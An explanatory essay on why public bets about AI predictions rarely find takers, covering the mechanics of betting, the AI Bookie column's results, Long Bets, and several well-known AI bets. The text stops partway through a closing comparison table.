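# Why public bets on AI predictions find few takers, and how bets can be collected better

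## What a public bet on a prediction is

A public bet on a prediction is an agreement between two people who disagree about a future event. They write down what would count as the event happening, each puts up money, and whoever is right takes it. Other people can read the terms and see who is on which side. The practice is old. *Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson, 1990) quotes a challenge from about 1651 by chemical physicians, whom the established physicians kept from teaching in the British schools. The chemical physicians proposed taking 200 or 500 poor people with fevers, dividing them between the two camps by lot, and counting the funerals. The reward would be 300 florins, deposited on both sides. The best-known modern case is the 1980 bet between the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich on the prices of five metals.

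People who make predictions about AI often hear that they should bet on them, but few do. Welty, Paritosh and Bollacker (2021) report in *Betting on bets* that everyone approved of the idea behind their AI Bookie column in *AI Magazine*, but that the column received almost no bets. Many conditions must be met before a bet exists, and a small invented example shows most of them.

### From an opinion to a payment

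Suppose that in October 2026 an engineer, Ingrid, says over lunch that household robots will soon be able to clear up a kitchen. Nobody can bet on that, because "soon" sets no deadline and clearing up a kitchen might mean only wiping the table. Her colleague Dev thinks she is too optimistic, so she makes her claim more precise. She says that by 31 December 2028, a robot on general sale will have unloaded a full dishwasher in a kitchen that is new to it, with no person steering it. This is a *proposition*, a statement that will be true or false by a given date. It leaves out part of what she meant, since she cared about the whole kitchen and it covers only the dishwasher. Most bets leave out part of the original idea in this way.

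Ingrid is confident, so she offers to risk $80 against $20. Each sum is a *stake*, their total is the *pot*, and their ratio, here 4 to 1, is the *odds*.

She still needs a *challenger*, the person who takes the other side. If she publishes only her prediction and hopes somebody will oppose it, she has made a *one-sided bet*. If she publishes the bet itself, including the stakes, for anyone to accept, she has made an *open offer*. Neither is a bet yet, because nobody has taken the other side. Long Bets, a website for predictions that run two years or more, also distinguishes predictions from bets. Under the Long Now Foundation's *The Rules of Long Bets*, anyone may challenge a published prediction, but there is no bet until the predictor has accepted the challenger and the two have agreed on the stakes.

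Dev volunteers, and he and Ingrid discover how much they have left open. How many plates make a dishwasher full? May the robot break one? What if an employee of the manufacturer watches through a camera and takes over for ten seconds when a pan gets stuck? What if nobody runs such a test before the end of 2028? Their written answers are the *resolution criteria*. They settle on at least forty items, one breakage at most, an hour at most, no remote control of any kind, and a test published by a newspaper or consumer magazine. If no such test has appeared by the end of 2028, Dev wins. That last rule is worth money to him, because a capable robot without a published test now counts as a failure, and Ingrid could fairly ask for better odds in return. They also choose Ruth, a colleague they both trust, as the *adjudicator*, the person who will apply the criteria.

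Ruth holds the $100 in *escrow* until the bet is over. Without escrow, Ingrid and Dev would each face *counterparty risk*, the chance that the other loses and doesn't pay, though two friends may trust each other enough to bet without it. The Long Now Foundation collects both stakes at the start as donations, and the winnings go to a charity the winner chooses. Jeff Kaufman, who has used several systems for long bets, writes in *Long Term Bets* that he thinks the foundation's system makes most sense for people who trust each other very little.

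In November 2028 a consumer magazine publishes its test. The robot has put away forty-three items in fifty minutes and cracked one glass, and nobody steered it. Ruth checks the article against the criteria, decides for Ingrid, and hands her the pot: her own $80 back, and Dev's $20. (On Long Bets the bettors close the matter themselves if both are alive and agree on who won. The foundation adjudicates only when that fails.)

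### What the odds imply

Take a bettor who risks a stake *s* to win an amount *w*, and who thinks the chance of winning is *p*. The average gain is *pw* − (1 − *p*)*s*, which is above zero whenever

*p* > *s* / (*s* + *w*).

The right-hand side is the bettor's own stake divided by the pot. It is the *break-even probability*: how likely bettors must think it is that they will win before the bet beats declining it. Dev risks $20 to win $80, so he gains on average if he thinks his chance of winning exceeds 20%. Ingrid needs to be more than 80% sure. At even odds, where the stakes are equal, the figure is 50% for both sides. (The formula ignores the two years during which the money sits idle, and that wait raises the bar for both of them.)

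Say that Ingrid gives her proposition a 90% chance and Dev gives it 60%.

| | Risks | Could win | Break-even probability | Own estimate of winning | Average gain, by own estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ingrid | $80 | $20 | 80% | 90% | $10 |
| Dev | $20 | $80 | 20% | 40% | $20 |

Ingrid and Dev both expect to profit, which is possible only because they disagree. At any single probability, one side's average gain equals the other's average loss. The price also has to fall between their two estimates, as 80% does here. They wouldn't bet at even odds, because Dev also thinks the robot will probably manage it, and he would be paying a 50% price for what he considers a 40% chance. Long Bets allows only even odds, on the grounds that a plain win or loss forces people to be clear about the terms. Ingrid and Dev therefore couldn't use it for this proposition, even though their estimates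 are thirty percentage points apart.

An offer to bet on one side of a prediction reveals only a limit on the probability the bettor assigns to it. Hanson imagines Alfred Wegener, whose theory of continental drift his contemporaries thought impossible, offering a token bet at 1 to 4. Wegener would in effect have claimed at least a 20% chance of being vindicated, though he might have thought the chance was much higher. His opponents would have had to bet against him or leave that claim unchallenged. To reveal an estimate, a forecaster has to be willing to take either side at the same odds, which sets both a lower and an upper limit. In Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), the economist Alex Tabarrok argued that Nate Silver, whose model of the 2012 American election put the odds on Obama at between 3 and 4 to 1, or 75% to 80%, should accept either side of a modest bet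 at those odds, and could even let a coin toss decide which.

### Predictions, surveys, platforms and prizes

Ingrid could have stated her proposition without betting on it. A bare prediction needs no opponent, and someone whose prediction fails loses nothing, though they may be embarrassed if somebody remembers it. She could also have given her 90% in a survey, perhaps after careful thought, but it would typically have been combined with other answers into a median, and no one would have held her to it.

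A forecasting platform comes closer to a public bet because it keeps score. Metaculus' *Official Competition Rules for the Bridgewater Open Forecasting Tournament* require a free account but no payment, let forecasters update as often as they like, and base prizes on a Peer Score, which compares each forecaster with the others on the same questions. On such a platform, Ingrid could lower her forecast from 90% to 70% the week a disappointing robot came out. She can't do that in her bet with Dev, because her odds were fixed when he accepted. But on the platform she wouldn't need to find someone to bet against her.

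In a bet, the loser pays whoever was right about the outcome, regardless of who brought it about. With a prize, the sponsor pays whoever achieves something, and those who try and fail lose only their effort. If Ingrid promised $80 to the first company whose robot passed the dishwasher test, she would be paying for the outcome she had predicted, and people who doubted her prediction would lose nothing if they were wrong.

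### What advocates want from bets

Much of the appeal of a public bet is that it replaces "soon" with a date. In *Place Your Bets*, the first AI Bookie column, Bollacker, Paritosh and Welty (2018) wanted predictions whose accuracy people could judge "clearly and unambiguously" when they came due. According to the *Betting* entry on the wiki of LessWrong, a forum on reasoning with a culture of betting, people should in general either accept a proposed bet or change their belief until the bet no longer looks profitable. Exceptions include doubt about whether the other side will pay.

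Tabarrok writes that a bet "costs the bullshitter more than the non-bullshitter". Ingrid really thinks the probability is 90%, so she expects to gain $10 from her bet. Someone who privately thinks it is 60%, but says 90% to sound bold, would expect to lose $20 on the same terms. So willingness to bet is some evidence that people mean what they say.

A public bet also leaves a record of what someone predicted and whether they were right. Hanson wanted academics to place at least token bets on their claims, and somebody to keep statistics on how well they did. Long Bets requires real names and permanently keeps each prediction and the argument for it. Bryan Caplan, an economist who bets often, argues in Bet On It's *The Silence of the Bets* that bets are a very good way to find out what people really think and who is right.

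Some of the benefit of a bet may come before anyone pays. Welty and colleagues found that each full bet in their column took several months to write, and that the writing often changed the disagreement and even the participants' positions. This is probably the most attractive argument for bets between researchers, though the benefit may not depend on stakes, since two people could draft a joint test of their disagreement without betting money on it.

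The economist Tyler Cowen, a persistent critic, feared that a duty to bet would become "a tax upon ideas", and suggested that people's investment portfolios are their real bets. Caplan replied on Econlib that the tax falls on false ideas, and on people who think out loud and then refuse to back down under constructive criticism. He added that portfolios are bets on only a narrow range of tightly bundled questions. He seems right about portfolios, since shares in a robot maker can fall for many reasons that have nothing to do with dishwashers. His answer on the tax is weaker, because it works only if people can easily withdraw a half-formed idea, and that is often hard to do in public.

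### What one outcome can show

Ingrid won, but neither result would have been strong evidence about whether a bystander should trust her judgement over Dev's. Suppose the bystander began by thinking it equally likely that her 90% or his 60% was the better estimate. The robot's success was 1.5 times as probable on her figure as on his, so the bystander's confidence that hers was better rises from 50% to 60%. Had the robot failed, that confidence would have fallen to 20%, a larger change, because failure was four times as probable on Dev's figure.

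The Simon–Ehrlich bet, which has been studied more than any other, also suggests that the result of a single bet depends partly on when it is made. The two men staked $1,000 on whether the inflation-adjusted price of a set of metals would rise over ten years. It fell, and Ehrlich paid. *Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2009) worked out who would have won over every ten-year period from 1900 to 2007, 98 in all, with an equal dollar amount of each metal at the start. Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of them, and 1980 to 1990 was among his fifteen worst. *Better lucky than good* (2022), which treats the bet as a short sale by Simon, also finds that Ehrlich should win more often than not if he builds the portfolio carefully. *Luck or insight?* (Pooley and Tupy, 2020) finds the opposite using prices from 1900 to 2019. Simon wins 69.9% of the time when the war years are left out, though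 he still loses about three times in ten. Consecutive ten-year periods share nine of their years, so none of these studies has close to a hundred independent trials.

Someone can lose a bet without changing their mind. Donella Meadows describes a $100 bet that the climate scientist James Hansen won when 1990 set the record on all three measures of temperature. His opponent, Ellsaesser, paid but kept his opinion, saying "I think he lucked out."

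Caplan accepts the point about single bets. In Bet On It's *What a Bet Shows*, he compares one win to one tennis match and a betting record to a ranking, and offers his own 14 wins out of 14 as evidence of skill. A long record is better evidence, but the count means little without the odds. Someone with no edge would win 14 independent bets in a row at even odds about once in 16,000 attempts. If each bet risked $80 to win $20, like Ingrid's, the same streak would happen about 4% of the time.

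The bets also have to be independent of one another, which is harder to check. Hanson describes Piers Corbyn, an astrophysicist who bet on the weather against a bookmaker and won 80% of about 25 bets a month for six months. Hanson estimated the chance of doing that by luck at between one in 200 and one in 10^20, depending on how independent the bets were. Bets on AI are probably far from independent. Ten bets on what AI systems will do by 2028 may nearly all depend on how fast the field moves, so someone who wins all ten may have been right only about the speed of progress.

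### Where a bet can fail to form

In July 2013 somebody asked on Twitter why people who favour betting don't bet more. Caplan answered that getting people who are wrong to bet "is like pulling teeth" (Econlib, 2013). He blames the opponents, and he may be partly right, but Ingrid and Dev could have failed to make a bet for several other reasons.

Ingrid might never have turned "soon" into a proposition precise enough to bet on; Welty and colleagues list the difficulty of finding real disagreements as an obstacle. She might have published her offer where no doubter would read it, or insisted on even odds. Dev might have decided that $80 in two years was not worth the trouble. He might have suspected that she had heard about a robot close to release. This is *adverse selection*, the danger that the people who offer bets are the ones who know something their challengers don't. He might not have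 wanted to risk losing in front of his colleagues. They might have disagreed about the ten-second takeover, or failed to find an adjudicator they both accepted or a safe place for the money. Ingrid might also have found no opponent, in which case she would have needed a *market maker*, a rule or program that always quotes a price, so that a bettor needs no named opponent.

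## The AI Bookie column: what was tried and what came back

The three people who ran AI Bookie were well placed to collect bets. Chris Welty and Praveen Paritosh were research scientists at Google, and Kurt Bollacker worked for the Long Now Foundation, which runs Long Bets. Their column appeared in *AI Magazine*, the quarterly of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). They called themselves the bookies but worked more like editors. They looked for researchers who disagreed, helped them write the disagreement down, and published it.

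In *Accentuating the “Magazine” in AI Magazine*, Goel (2018), the new editor, wrote that most past issues had been collections of technical articles on a single topic and that he wanted more variety. The first AI Bookie column, *Place Your Bets*, came out that winter. Its subtitle included the term "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree jointly design a test of their disagreement. The column's editors wanted rigorous arguments on both sides and outcomes that would teach other researchers something, and did not want to add to the pundit predictions in the media. They discouraged bets that were too general to evaluate or too specific to one institution or person. A companion website, AI Bets, would document the predictions and bets, and the column would print the highlights.

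Discouraging narrow bets probably had a drawback, because some of the easiest AI predictions to judge are about one company, such as whether it will release a certain product by a certain date. People argue about these predictions all the time. Bets about the whole field may be more useful to science, but they are harder to define precisely.

The column's bets don't seem to have involved money. *Will Machine Learning Outgrow Human Labeling?* (Schaekermann, Homan and colleagues, 2020) gives no stakes or odds for its bet, and the editors' later invitation to new bettors didn't ask for any. A bettor picked a side, pro or con, and risked being wrong in print. Someone who was 55% sure of a claim would have signed the same bet as someone who was 95% sure. Fear of losing money therefore probably doesn't explain why so few researchers came forward, and the hope of winning money can't have attracted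 them.

### Open invitations

Welty and colleagues expected researchers to start their own bets once they saw the value of making them, so the editors' main way of attracting bets was to print finished ones.

This plan needed examples, and each one took months to produce. *AI Magazine* published nine quarterly issues from winter 2018 to winter 2020, and the editors had three full bets to put in them, roughly one a year when a quarterly column needed four. By late 2020, Schaekermann and colleagues were admitting to a "hard time" filling the column, even though support for the idea had been "tremendous" ("unanimous" in the web edition of the same bet). Neither version gives the number of people asked, so this approval is best read as what researchers tended to say, without committing to anything, when the editors described the idea to them.

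The editors also tried one-sided bets. Early in the column's run, they printed ten predictions by Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, and presented them as bets awaiting challengers. A reader who wanted to bet only had to disagree with one prediction and write in, since Horvitz had supplied the topics and was himself the opponent. By 2021, no challenger had emerged.

None of Horvitz's ten predictions drew a challenger, but this is weaker evidence against one-sided bets than ten separate trials would be. The predictions all came from one person and appeared in one column, so a reader who skipped it missed them all. Readers may also have agreed with Horvitz, found the predictions hard to bet on, or not wanted to oppose a well-known researcher in public.

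The third open invitation was the AI Bets website. The column's summaries repeatedly ended by sending readers there to place their own bets, and by 2021 the site also listed potential bets that visitors could claim. None of the column's three full bets came from the site, and Welty and colleagues write that all three took "direct, in-person arm twisting".

### Three bets made in person

One bet was about whether voice interfaces would become the standard way to use computers. One of the editors was a bettor, so the disagreement came partly from the organisers.

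Goel, the magazine's editor, recruited people for another bet at the 2018 AAAI Spring Symposium, some months before the column began. Welty and colleagues describe it as a bet about autonomous weapons. It appeared in the fall 2019 issue, about a year and a half after the symposium, as *Will a Self-Authorizing AI-Based System Take Control from a Human Operator?* AAAI's preview of that issue (2019) lists the bet's contributors as William Lawless, Ranjeev Mittu and Donald Sofge. The same three, with a fourth author, also wrote the introduction to the issue's special topic, human-machine teams. Lawless had helped organise nine AAAI symposia by then. The contributors already knew the society well and were writing for Goel's magazine on almost the same subject, so a bet was probably a much smaller step for them than for a reader who came across the column by chance.

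The third bet, on human labelling, began at a workshop on subjectivity, ambiguity and disagreement at the 2019 Web Conference. The editors used an hour of the workshop to give participants ideas for bets, split them into groups, and have each group take sides and draft arguments for both. One group had enough energy and interest in both sides to keep working for nearly a year, until its bet was ready to publish. Welty and colleagues don't report how many groups there were, or whether people chose their sides or were assigned them. The second omission matters because people who take sides for an exercise may not have disagreed beforehand. If the labelling bet began that way, the group found its disagreement by working on the bet, and other researchers may not need to disagree before they start either.

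The group bet on whether machine learning would come to rely less on data that people have labelled, for instance by marking which photographs contain a tumour. Mike Schaekermann, a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo, and Christopher Homan of the Rochester Institute of Technology bet that it would. Lora Aroyo of Google Research and Paritosh, one of the column's editors, bet against them.

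The editors wanted bets to produce exchanges like theirs. Schaekermann and Homan argued that wearable sensors would directly record much of what now takes a person's judgement, and that medical researchers would train systems on patients' later outcomes, because doctors often disagree about a diagnosis. Aroyo and Paritosh replied that cheap, passively collected data already existed in many fields and had not replaced labels. They wrote that search engines collect enormous numbers of clicks, yet the need for human judgements keeps growing. They added that researchers would need human labels just to discover the biases in such data.

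The two sides agreed about the facts on one point but drew opposite conclusions from them. Schaekermann and Homan claimed that the "gearheads" who understand the mathematics often lack the temperament for collecting annotations from people, and would therefore choose data that a machine can gather. Aroyo and Paritosh called this a sad but accurate picture of the field. They still expected labelling to grow, because funders such as the US National Science Foundation were encouraging engineers to work with psychologists and linguists. Two people writing separate opinion pieces might never have discovered this agreement.

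Schaekermann and colleagues call the process valuable, "delightful even", and say that it led to many ideas for side projects. This is good evidence that the one group that kept going for the year enjoyed the work, but those who dropped out after the workshop might describe it differently.

| What the editors tried | Effort | Result by 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Printing finished bets as examples | Several months of writing for each example | No full bets started by readers |
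| Printing Horvitz's ten predictions | Ten predictions from one researcher | No challengers |
| Inviting bets through the column and website | A standing invitation | No full bets |
| Joining a bet themselves | Several months of writing | The voice bet |
| Recruiting at the 2018 AAAI Spring Symposium | Goel's approach in person, then several months of writing | The weapons bet |
| Running an hour of a 2019 workshop | One hour with groups, then nearly a year of work | The labelling bet |

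In the table, recruitment in person looks like the only method that worked, and it may well have been. But Welty and colleagues don't report how many people they or Goel approached without success, so nobody can calculate a success rate. Goel's method was excellent if he asked three people at the symposium and all of them agreed, but hardly better than a printed invitation if he had to ask sixty to get the same three.

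The count of three bets also slightly overstates the column's success. Welty and colleagues mention that an editor was a bettor in the voice bet, but Paritosh, another editor, was a bettor in the labelling bet, so the organisers had to fill a place in two of the three bets. Three of the four people in the labelling bet also worked at Google, as did two of the three editors. Only the weapons bet lists no editor among its contributors, and it came from the editor-in-chief's own recruiting. The column was meant to encourage two researchers to decide by themselves to settle an argument with a bet, and none of the three is a clear case of that.

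### Why so few, in the editors' view

Embarrassment is one of three obstacles that Welty and colleagues discuss. One side of every bet turns out to be wrong, so before anyone looks at the arguments, a bettor has a 50% chance of what they call public "shaming". Scientists rarely run so high a risk of being publicly wrong. AI researchers report almost only positive results, and a paper succeeds by ranking above the other 80% of submissions to a conference. The editors think that this sometimes does harm, and that science becomes better and more reproducible when a colleague sets out to doubt a result. If they are right about embarrassment, the public doubt that most attracted them to the column also kept other researchers away.

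Another obstacle is that bets take time and may earn researchers little credit. The labelling bet took nearly a year and came to four pages with six authors. Researchers build their reputations through publications, citations and, more recently, places on leaderboards, which rank AI systems by test score. The editors answer that a bet in their column was an archival, peer-reviewed publication, and that having an opponent made the review in some ways more rigorous than a journal's. They concede that a bet might not carry a journal's prestige.

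The remaining obstacle is finding something to bet about. The editors say that scientists learn to form hypotheses and design experiments to prove them, but nobody trains them to find areas of true disagreement, which is very hard.

Only this last obstacle led to a new plan. In the abstract on Google Research's website, Welty and colleagues say they reviewed their methods and "conclude that people need ideas for bets to make". The article itself is less definite, presenting the shortage of ideas as one obstacle among several. It reports no survey or interviews of researchers who had declined to bet, so the diagnosis is the editors' own interpretation of why few people bet.

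The AI Bookie column's own results only partly support its diagnosis that people lack ideas for bets. The workshop participants got ideas, and one group produced a bet, but they also had opponents, an hour set aside, and organisers in the room. Horvitz's readers got ten ideas and a willing opponent, but no bet resulted. The clearest difference is that somebody asked the workshop participants in person. One success and one failure are too few to put much weight on that difference, but it explains the results at least as well as a shortage of ideas does.

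### The five seed bets

The editors responded by writing some bets themselves. *Betting on bets* appeared online on 19 April 2021 and in print in the magazine's fall issue (AAAI, 2021). It contained five *seed bets*, which are draft propositions that an organiser writes for others to take sides on.

| Topic | Draft claim | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI bias | Some kinds of bias, such as gender or racial bias, will be a solved problem in a task such as facial recognition | Within five years |
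| Fifth sentence prediction | Neural networks or some other AI technology will be able to predict the fifth sentence of a text from the first four | In two years |
| Emotion recognition | Machines will be as good as humans at telling what someone feels from facial expressions, sounds and context | In five years |
| Big models | Models with huge numbers of parameters will prove too expensive, in money and environmental damage, for what they gain on specified problems | Within three years |
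| Fake news | AI systems will reliably detect deliberately falsified news stories | By 2030 |

The editors took no side, so anyone could bet for or against a claim. They also invited bettors to make a claim broader or narrower, move the deadline, change the criteria for judging it or add context. The starting date was imprecise, since five years ended in April 2026 if counted from the web edition and that autumn if counted from the printed issue.

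The editors required only a bet statement, a position for or against it, and a rationale of up to 500 words. Suggesting possible challengers was optional. The editors told people not to worry if their ideas were half-formed and offered to help assemble the rest. They said that, ideally, researchers would propose their own ideas.

The seed bets were a sensible way to get people started, but they did much less to help with the months that followed. Researchers who took one up would still have to clarify its terms and make it possible to judge. For someone who had stayed away for lack of time, a seed bet would have saved only the search for a topic, which may have been the shortest part of the work.

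A seed bet also needs more recruiting than a one-sided bet, because it starts with nobody committed and needs two people, while each of Horvitz's predictions needed only one more. The editors seem to have expected this, since they promised to recruit researchers to take sides as well as to supply the ideas. Recruiting was probably the right decision in practice, but it made the seed bets a poor test of the editors' diagnosis, because if one had become a full bet, nobody could have told whether the idea or the recruiting was responsible.

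### After 2021

It is unclear what became of the seed bets. In July 2026, the AI Bookie page of AAAI's online magazine listed only the labelling bet and *Betting on bets*. The page is incomplete, because it lacks the voice and weapons bets, which the editors also published. Searches in 2026 found no later column, and so no sign that anyone had claimed a seed bet. They also found no page from the AI Bets website, so it is uncertain whether the site still works. Bettors could have made arrangements there that never appeared in the magazine.

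The seed bets have no known result, so they are not evidence for or against the diagnosis behind them. The column's end does not show that ready-made ideas failed too. Columns also end because their editors change jobs or a magazine changes its format, and a bet that takes a year to write can be abandoned at any stage for reasons unrelated to its topic.

The labelling bet has come due. The bettors agreed to compare papers from 2020 with papers from 2025 at three conferences. One of them, NeurIPS, meets in December, so they could hardly have reached a verdict before 2026. The comparison is also a lot of work. They planned to draw 60 papers from each conference each year and have one bettor from each side check every paper. For 2020 and 2025 alone, that comes to 360 papers and 720 readings, or 180 readings for each of the four bettors if they split the work equally. It is unclear whether they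 have done the comparison.

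## Other public offers and how many found a taker

Welty and colleagues wrote that their requests for bets met "nearly universal silence". Their column may have had the wrong readers, so this section looks at offers made elsewhere. Long Bets is the most useful comparison because it lists the predictions that nobody has taken up as well as those that became bets. Other offers appear on forums, blogs and social media, where people mostly remember the ones that led to a bet.

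### Long Bets

Long Bets opened in 2002. Business Insider reports that two grants from Jeff Bezos made it possible, and that co-founder Kevin Kelly took the idea from a 1995 bet about the fate of the world in 2020.

The Long Now Foundation charges $50 to publish a prediction, which must be about something that matters to society or science. A challenger has to argue the opposite case, and if the two agree to bet, each puts up at least $200, with the $50 counting towards the predictor's share. Paying the $50 doesn't commit the predictor to a bet, so most entries are one-sided, and a challenger still has to negotiate the terms.

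The pseudonymous writer Gwern counted the entries on Long Bets in February 2017, when the site was almost 15 years old. In *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, he reports 29 bets, nine of them finished, and about 207 predictions without an opponent. About 12% of the entries had become bets.

The chance that a published prediction attracts a challenger is probably lower than that, because some pairs arrive at the site with a bet already in mind. The site's first bet looks like one of these. Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. To pass, a computer must convince human judges, over a text connection, that it is a person. The inventor Ray Kurzweil took the other side, for a pot of $20,000. Kapor already answers Kurzweil by name in his published argument for *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), so he evidently knew who his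 opponent would be when he wrote it.

On the other hand, many of the 207 predictions could never have become bets. Gwern thought a good number were vague, impossible to judge or out of date. One predictor expected people to stop thinking of time as a line and to see it as "a polarity between content and context". But even if half of the 207 were hopeless, the 29 bets would make up only 22% of the remaining predictions and bets combined.

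Given these figures, the AI Bookie column's failure to find a challenger for Horvitz looks fairly ordinary. If each of his ten predictions had a 12% chance of attracting a challenger, independently of the others, the chance that none would was about 27%. With a 22% chance each, it was about 8%. The ten predictions weren't really independent, so the chance of finding no challengers was higher than these estimates.

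Most of the bets on Long Bets date from its first few years. Nine years ago, Gwern counted about ten made after 2005, fewer than one a year. He blamed the compulsory even odds, the poor return on money locked up for years, and a lack of maintenance and publicity. He also noted that the website had been nearly unusable for several years. The count therefore reflects how the foundation ran the site as well as how willing people are to bet.

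Too few of the entries are about AI to calculate a separate rate for them. The bets still running in 2017 included the one on the Turing test and a $2,000 bet on whether passengers would routinely fly in pilotless planes by 2030. Gwern also listed 65 predictions that were due by 2035 and still open to challenge. A few are about artificial life, and one is that self-replicating machines will be commonplace by 2020. The clearest AI entry is a prediction that no fully autonomous car, including Google's, would be on sale to the general public by 2025. Gwern gave it a 20% chance, which made him a plausible opponent, but he spent his money on bets against predictions that were easier to beat.

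### When a challenger comes forward and the predictor doesn't

Gwern set aside $1,200, roughly what he had planned to give to charity that year, and between 24 April and 16 May 2017 he challenged four predictors to bet. One had predicted that the technology to "fax" solid objects, such as books and jewellery, would exist by 2020. Another had made the prediction about self-replicating machines. The third expected urban farms to replace 10% of Chicago's city produce by 2020, and the fourth expected Turkey's president Erdoğan to be convicted or flee the country by the same year. Gwern gave each prediction at most a 5% chance of coming true.

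Gwern reports one reply, from the author of the Erdoğan prediction, who expressed interest after three days and began negotiating new terms with him. Overall, he says, predictors accepted few or none of his offers.

This is a small trial, and some of the predictors may have forgotten entries they published years before. But it makes the figure of one in eight harder to interpret. These people had stated a belief in public under their real names, and someone had offered to bet money against them. At least some predictions on Long Bets seem to lack an opponent because the predictor no longer wants one.

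Leaving out the expired predictions that were hardest to judge, Gwern found that more than three times as many had turned out false as true. Someone who had bet against all of them at even odds would have won at least three-quarters of the bets. Either very few people noticed this, or those who did thought a donation to their favourite charity wasn't worth the trouble, or the predictors refused to bet. The lists of predictions and bets don't show which of these explanations is right.

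Long Bets is also relevant to the AI Bookie editors' belief that people need ideas for bets. Its visitors had about 207 ideas to choose from, each with a named person on one side. Gwern considered only 65 of them usable, but that was still far more than the editors' five seed bets.

### Offers to one named person

In 2022 Elon Musk said he would be surprised if artificial general intelligence, a machine roughly as capable as a person at most kinds of thinking, had not arrived by 2029. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of such claims, publicly offered to bet against him. Others added money, raising the offer to $500,000. Musk does not appear to have accepted.

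The widely publicized offer of half a million dollars drew no more takers than the ten predictions in a quarterly magazine. But only one person could have accepted it, and he had little reason to, because the money was trivial to him and accepting would have tied him to a date he had mentioned in passing. Marcus later agreed on a different AI bet with Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, so Marcus himself was not the obstacle.

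Simon's bet with Ehrlich also began as a public challenge to one person, and Ehrlich accepted. Ehrlich had written that he would take even money that England would not exist in the year 2000. Simon answered him in the journal *Social Science Quarterly* with an offer to bet on the price of raw materials, and let him choose the materials and any date more than a year away. The offer was hard to refuse gracefully, because Ehrlich had already said he was ready to gamble and could hardly complain about terms he could choose himself.

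Two people who disagree and are willing in principle to bet may still fail to arrange one. In 2004 the magazine *Reason* reported that the climate scientist Richard Lindzen would take bets that global average temperatures would be lower in 20 years. James Annan, another climate scientist, contacted him to arrange a bet. They exchanged proposals but could not agree on terms, so a count of bets would not include their attempt.

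### Barnett and Besiroglu's offer

The best-documented open offer to bet on AI came from Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu in 2022. In a LessWrong post, someone had urged the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, to raise the alarm about *short timelines*. This is the view that AI as capable as people, or close to it, is only a few years away. Barnett and Besiroglu thought the post badly overstated its case and replied by offering to bet up to $1,000.

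They named seven milestones and bet that no more than one of them would happen in time. One was a score above 90% on MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions. Another was meeting the IMO Grand Challenge, which requires an AI system that can win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A third required Tesla's self-driving software to make fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. A fourth required a robot to reliably wash dishes, unload them from an ordinary dishwasher and stack them in a cabinet, without breaking anything and in less than 120% of the average human time.

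Readers could choose between two versions:

- For milestones reached by 1 January 2026, the odds were even. A challenger had to be more than 50% sure that at least two of the seven would happen.
- For 1 January 2030, the odds were 3 to 1 in Barnett and Besiroglu's favour. A challenger risked three dollars to win one, and so had to be more than 75% sure.

Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 version.

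The post was widely read but had only two takers, who used up the whole $1,000. Other readers also wanted to bet. One asked whether he was too late, and another was willing to take the 2030 version if a deliberate slowdown by the major AI laboratories would cancel it. The number of takers was therefore limited by how much Barnett and Besiroglu were prepared to lose, and it is only a minimum for how many people would have bet. Some readers objected to the terms, often because money paid in 2030 would be worth little to them if they turned out to be right.

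The takers won. Barnett thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet when he made it, but at those odds he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. A few months later, Google's Minerva model scored more than 50% on MATH, up from a previous published best of 6.9%. Barnett downloaded the problems and found that many were much easier than he had assumed. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to about 50% for the 2026 version and 25% for the 2030 one. He conceded in March 2023, and Besiroglu conceded that December, two years before the earlier deadline and six before the later one.

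Barnett wrote in a comment on *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a play-money market about the bet, that his timelines had been too long and that he had not thought carefully enough. In a retrospective on the bet, he said he was surprised more people hadn't wanted to bet against him, because anyone familiar with the benchmarks could probably have seen that his predictions were poor. His surprise is only partly justified, since he and Besiroglu had committed all their money. Still, if the mistake was so easy to see, one might have expected dozens of people to ask for a share.

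### The bet on an AI crash

Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025), in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, announced a bet with much larger stakes. Remmelt risked $5,000 to win $25,000 from Abramovitch if the AI market crashed by the end of 2026. To expect a profit, he had to think a crash had more than a one-in-six chance.

"Crash" is about as vague as "soon", so they had to pin it down. Remmelt and Abramovitch agreed that at least two of these conditions would have to hold:

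- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's revenue from data centres falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter before the end of 2026.

Meeting these conditions would have taken a collapse, not just an ordinary bad year. Anthropic's revenue was already running at about $1 billion a year in January 2025, so it would have had to fall by more than half.

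Remmelt had effectively lost the bet long before its deadline. In 2026 a commenter on Remmelt and Abramovitch's post took a low estimate of OpenAI's revenue, $20 billion a year, and calculated that it had made $3.3 billion in January and February alone, twice the threshold for the whole year. Anthropic had passed its threshold too. Two of the three conditions could no longer be met, so Remmelt could not win whatever happened to Nvidia. Abramovitch wrote that he had asked for payment and would happily make a similar bet again. It is unclear whether Remmelt has paid or whether anybody took up the new offer.

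The bettors wanted the money for different reasons. Abramovitch, an experienced trader and forecaster, wanted a profit, which he would probably donate. Remmelt treated the bet as a hedge, because it would pay him when he had a use for the money. If a crash weakened AI companies, he planned to give his winnings to someone who would organise communities to resist them. A bettor with this kind of plan may accept odds that look unattractive on probability alone.

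One reader asked what the bet achieved that a bet of $50 against $250 would not. Abramovitch answered that small bets allow "cheap signaling". He has a point, since almost anyone can afford to lose $50 to look confident. But larger stakes also reduce the number of people who can accept, which matters when a bet is meant to attract strangers.

### What the successful offers had in common

| Offer | Proposition | Odds | Stakes | Takers | Outcome |
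| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kapor, 2002 | No computer passes the Turing test by 2029 | Even | $20,000 pot | Kurzweil | Open until 2029 |
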